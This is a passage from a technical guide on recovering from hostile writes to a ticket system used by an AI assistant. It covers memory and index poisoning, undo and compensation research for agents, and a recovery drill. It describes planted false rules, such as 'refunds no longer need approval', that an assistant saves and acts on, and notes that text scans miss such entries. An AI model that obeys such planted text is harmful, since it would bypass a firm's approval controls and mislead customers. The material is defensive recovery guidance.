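The firm then has to find out what people and programs did because of a hostile write. On the ticket above, a worker who replied on day 5 would have sent the answer to the thief. Restoring the address doesn't retrieve that message, so the firm must tell the customer and send the answer again. *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends that every external effect carry a link to the records that justified it. With those links, a firm can trace one bad record to a limited list of effects to check. The firm here can build such a list if the assistant's log shows which tickets the model read before each action.

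### The assistant's memory and search index

Many assistants save notes between conversations (memory) and keep a searchable copy of documents (an index). Suppose the thief wrote in a ticket that refunds no longer need approval, and the assistant saved this as a note. Correcting the ticket would not remove the note. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how deleted content can return through summaries, indexes and copies.

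The firm can delete the index and rebuild it from the repaired tickets, but the notes are harder to rebuild because they may contain facts that exist nowhere else. In the *MemSecBench* (2026) tests, agents removed the hostile content in 86% of poisoned cases but kept the harmless notes in only 62.5%, and did both in about 56%.

*memorywire* (2026) compared ways of cleaning a memory that contained 30 hostile entries, and found that rollback and records of where each entry came from worked best. Scanning the text for suspicious content scored 0.036, on a scale where doing nothing scores zero, because a plausible false statement looks like any other entry. When a hostile instruction was part of an otherwise true entry, every automatic method failed unless it also destroyed the true part, so a person needs to review those entries.

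Returning the whole memory to an earlier checkpoint is simpler, but the agent would lose any useful notes saved since then. *ElephantAgent* (2026) restored the checkpoint in 10 of 10 trials, in about two seconds each, and made the poisoned state unusable afterwards. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes tracing which of the agent's steps relied on a bad note and repeating only those. The paper acknowledges that this can't undo irreversible effects outside the agent.

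### Research on undo and transactions for agents

Researchers have built several systems that let an agent reverse its own actions. Most adapt the saga, a database technique from 1987 that divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with another that compensates for it.

Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) logs each tool call. If a call fails, RAC retries it and looks for an alternative, then compensates for the completed calls in reverse order. The developer of an MCP server can name a compensating tool, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", in the tool definition. If none is named, a language model looks for one.

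*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 97% to 100% on customer-service tasks, compared with 45% to 90% for a plain agent. Handing the task to a person counted as success. In a harder test, the third of three bookings always failed and the agent had to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with one model and in none of three with a more advanced one.

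If RAC finds no compensating tool for a call, by default it treats the call as having no side effects, which would be dangerous after an attack. The firm should instead consider the call unrepaired until someone has checked it. It should also review any compensating tool that a connector names, because a hostile server could name a harmful one.

*SagaLLM* (2025) describes a system that records which operations depend on which, so that it can plan the compensation. According to *POLAR* (2026), STRATUS, a system that repairs faults in cloud services, instead keeps a stack of its actions and reverses them if a repair makes the fault worse. Chen (2025) reports in *STRATUS* that the system's success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents on two benchmarks.

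#### Holding effects back until a check

Other systems delay an action until they have checked the whole task. Cordon makes file changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing messages in a queue. Before releasing anything, it checks how the steps fit together, for example whether a message contains text derived from a secret. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested *Cordon* on 45 risky workflows they built. It stopped all 45 before any harm occurred, while methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Cordon can't take back a message after releasing it.

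*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts actions by whether they can be reversed. It carries out reversible actions immediately and reverses them if the task fails, but holds emails and other irreversible actions until the end. In a set of retail tasks where 30% of tool calls were made to fail, Atomix finished 57% of the tasks without leaving errors behind, compared with 0% to 7% for most alternatives. Replaying from a checkpoint reached 53%, but it can't unsend an email. In a separate test, Atomix blocked all 500 invalid emails and sent all 500 valid ones. This depends on someone having correctly labelled email as irreversible.

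None of these systems would have helped directly in case A, where the thief bypassed the assistant. They would help more when hostile text steers the assistant. Outside services could make repairs easier by supporting undo. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that each reply from a service include instructions for undoing the action and the deadline.

#### Results in real use

Public reports from real use are much less encouraging than the benchmarks. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collects 128 reports of people using a recovery feature in 38 agent products and frameworks. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one and 45 a failure. Rollback fully succeeded in one of 15 reports, and in some of the failures it deleted the user's own work. Logs did best, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because they let people find and repair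 the damage themselves.

These figures aren't failure rates, because most of the reports come from public bug trackers, where people write when something breaks. A clearer gap is that none of the 38 products could compensate for an agent's completed actions in outside systems. Hapuarachchi also co-authored RAC, which has this capability, but readers can easily check the finding against the products' documentation.

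Researchers have paid little attention to recovery in general. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) counted 452 safeguards in the literature on attacks against AI agents, and only two concerned recovery. For now, the firm should expect to write its own correction program and do much of the review by hand.

### A recovery drill

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to test their recovery procedures. The firm can test its own on a copy of the ticket system with invented customers. One tester damages the copy and hides the list of correct answers from the staff who make the repairs.

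1. Save a backup, then make 300 writes under the connector's identity: 270 with matching requests, 24 hostile, and six that the logs can't explain. On five tickets, let a legitimate edit follow a hostile one.
2. Let one hostile write change a contact address, and have the assistant send a test message to it. Let another add a false rule that the assistant saves in its memory and index.
3. Create a key that isn't in the approved registry, and change one live setting. Then try to add the key to the registry with only one person's approval.
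4. Give staff the backup and the logs. Stop their correction program halfway, restart it, and run it once more after it has finished.
5. Repeat the classification with one day of the assistant's log withheld.

| Check | The drill passes if |
|---|---|
| Classification | Staff find all 24 hostile writes and mark the six unexplained ones as unknown |
| Repair | Staff have reversed or compensated for every hostile write, and all 270 legitimate writes remain |
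| Repetition | The extra run changes no record and sends no message |
| Registry | The loop saves the key's details before disabling it and restores the setting, and the registry refuses the one-person change |
| Memory and index | The assistant no longer finds the false rule, and notes from other tickets remain |
| Missing log | Staff mark that day's unmatched writes as unknown unless other evidence identifies the thief |
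| Written report | It lists the test message and anything else that staff couldn't undo |

The written report should follow the standard in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) by stating which affected items staff repaired and tested, which they couldn't reach, and what remains uncertain.

Even if staff find all 24 hostile writes, their true detection rate could be as low as 88%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, they would miss about 28 of the 240 hostile writes in case A. The firm should therefore keep the baseline and the logs after a real repair, so that it can reopen the work if a customer later reports a wrong record.
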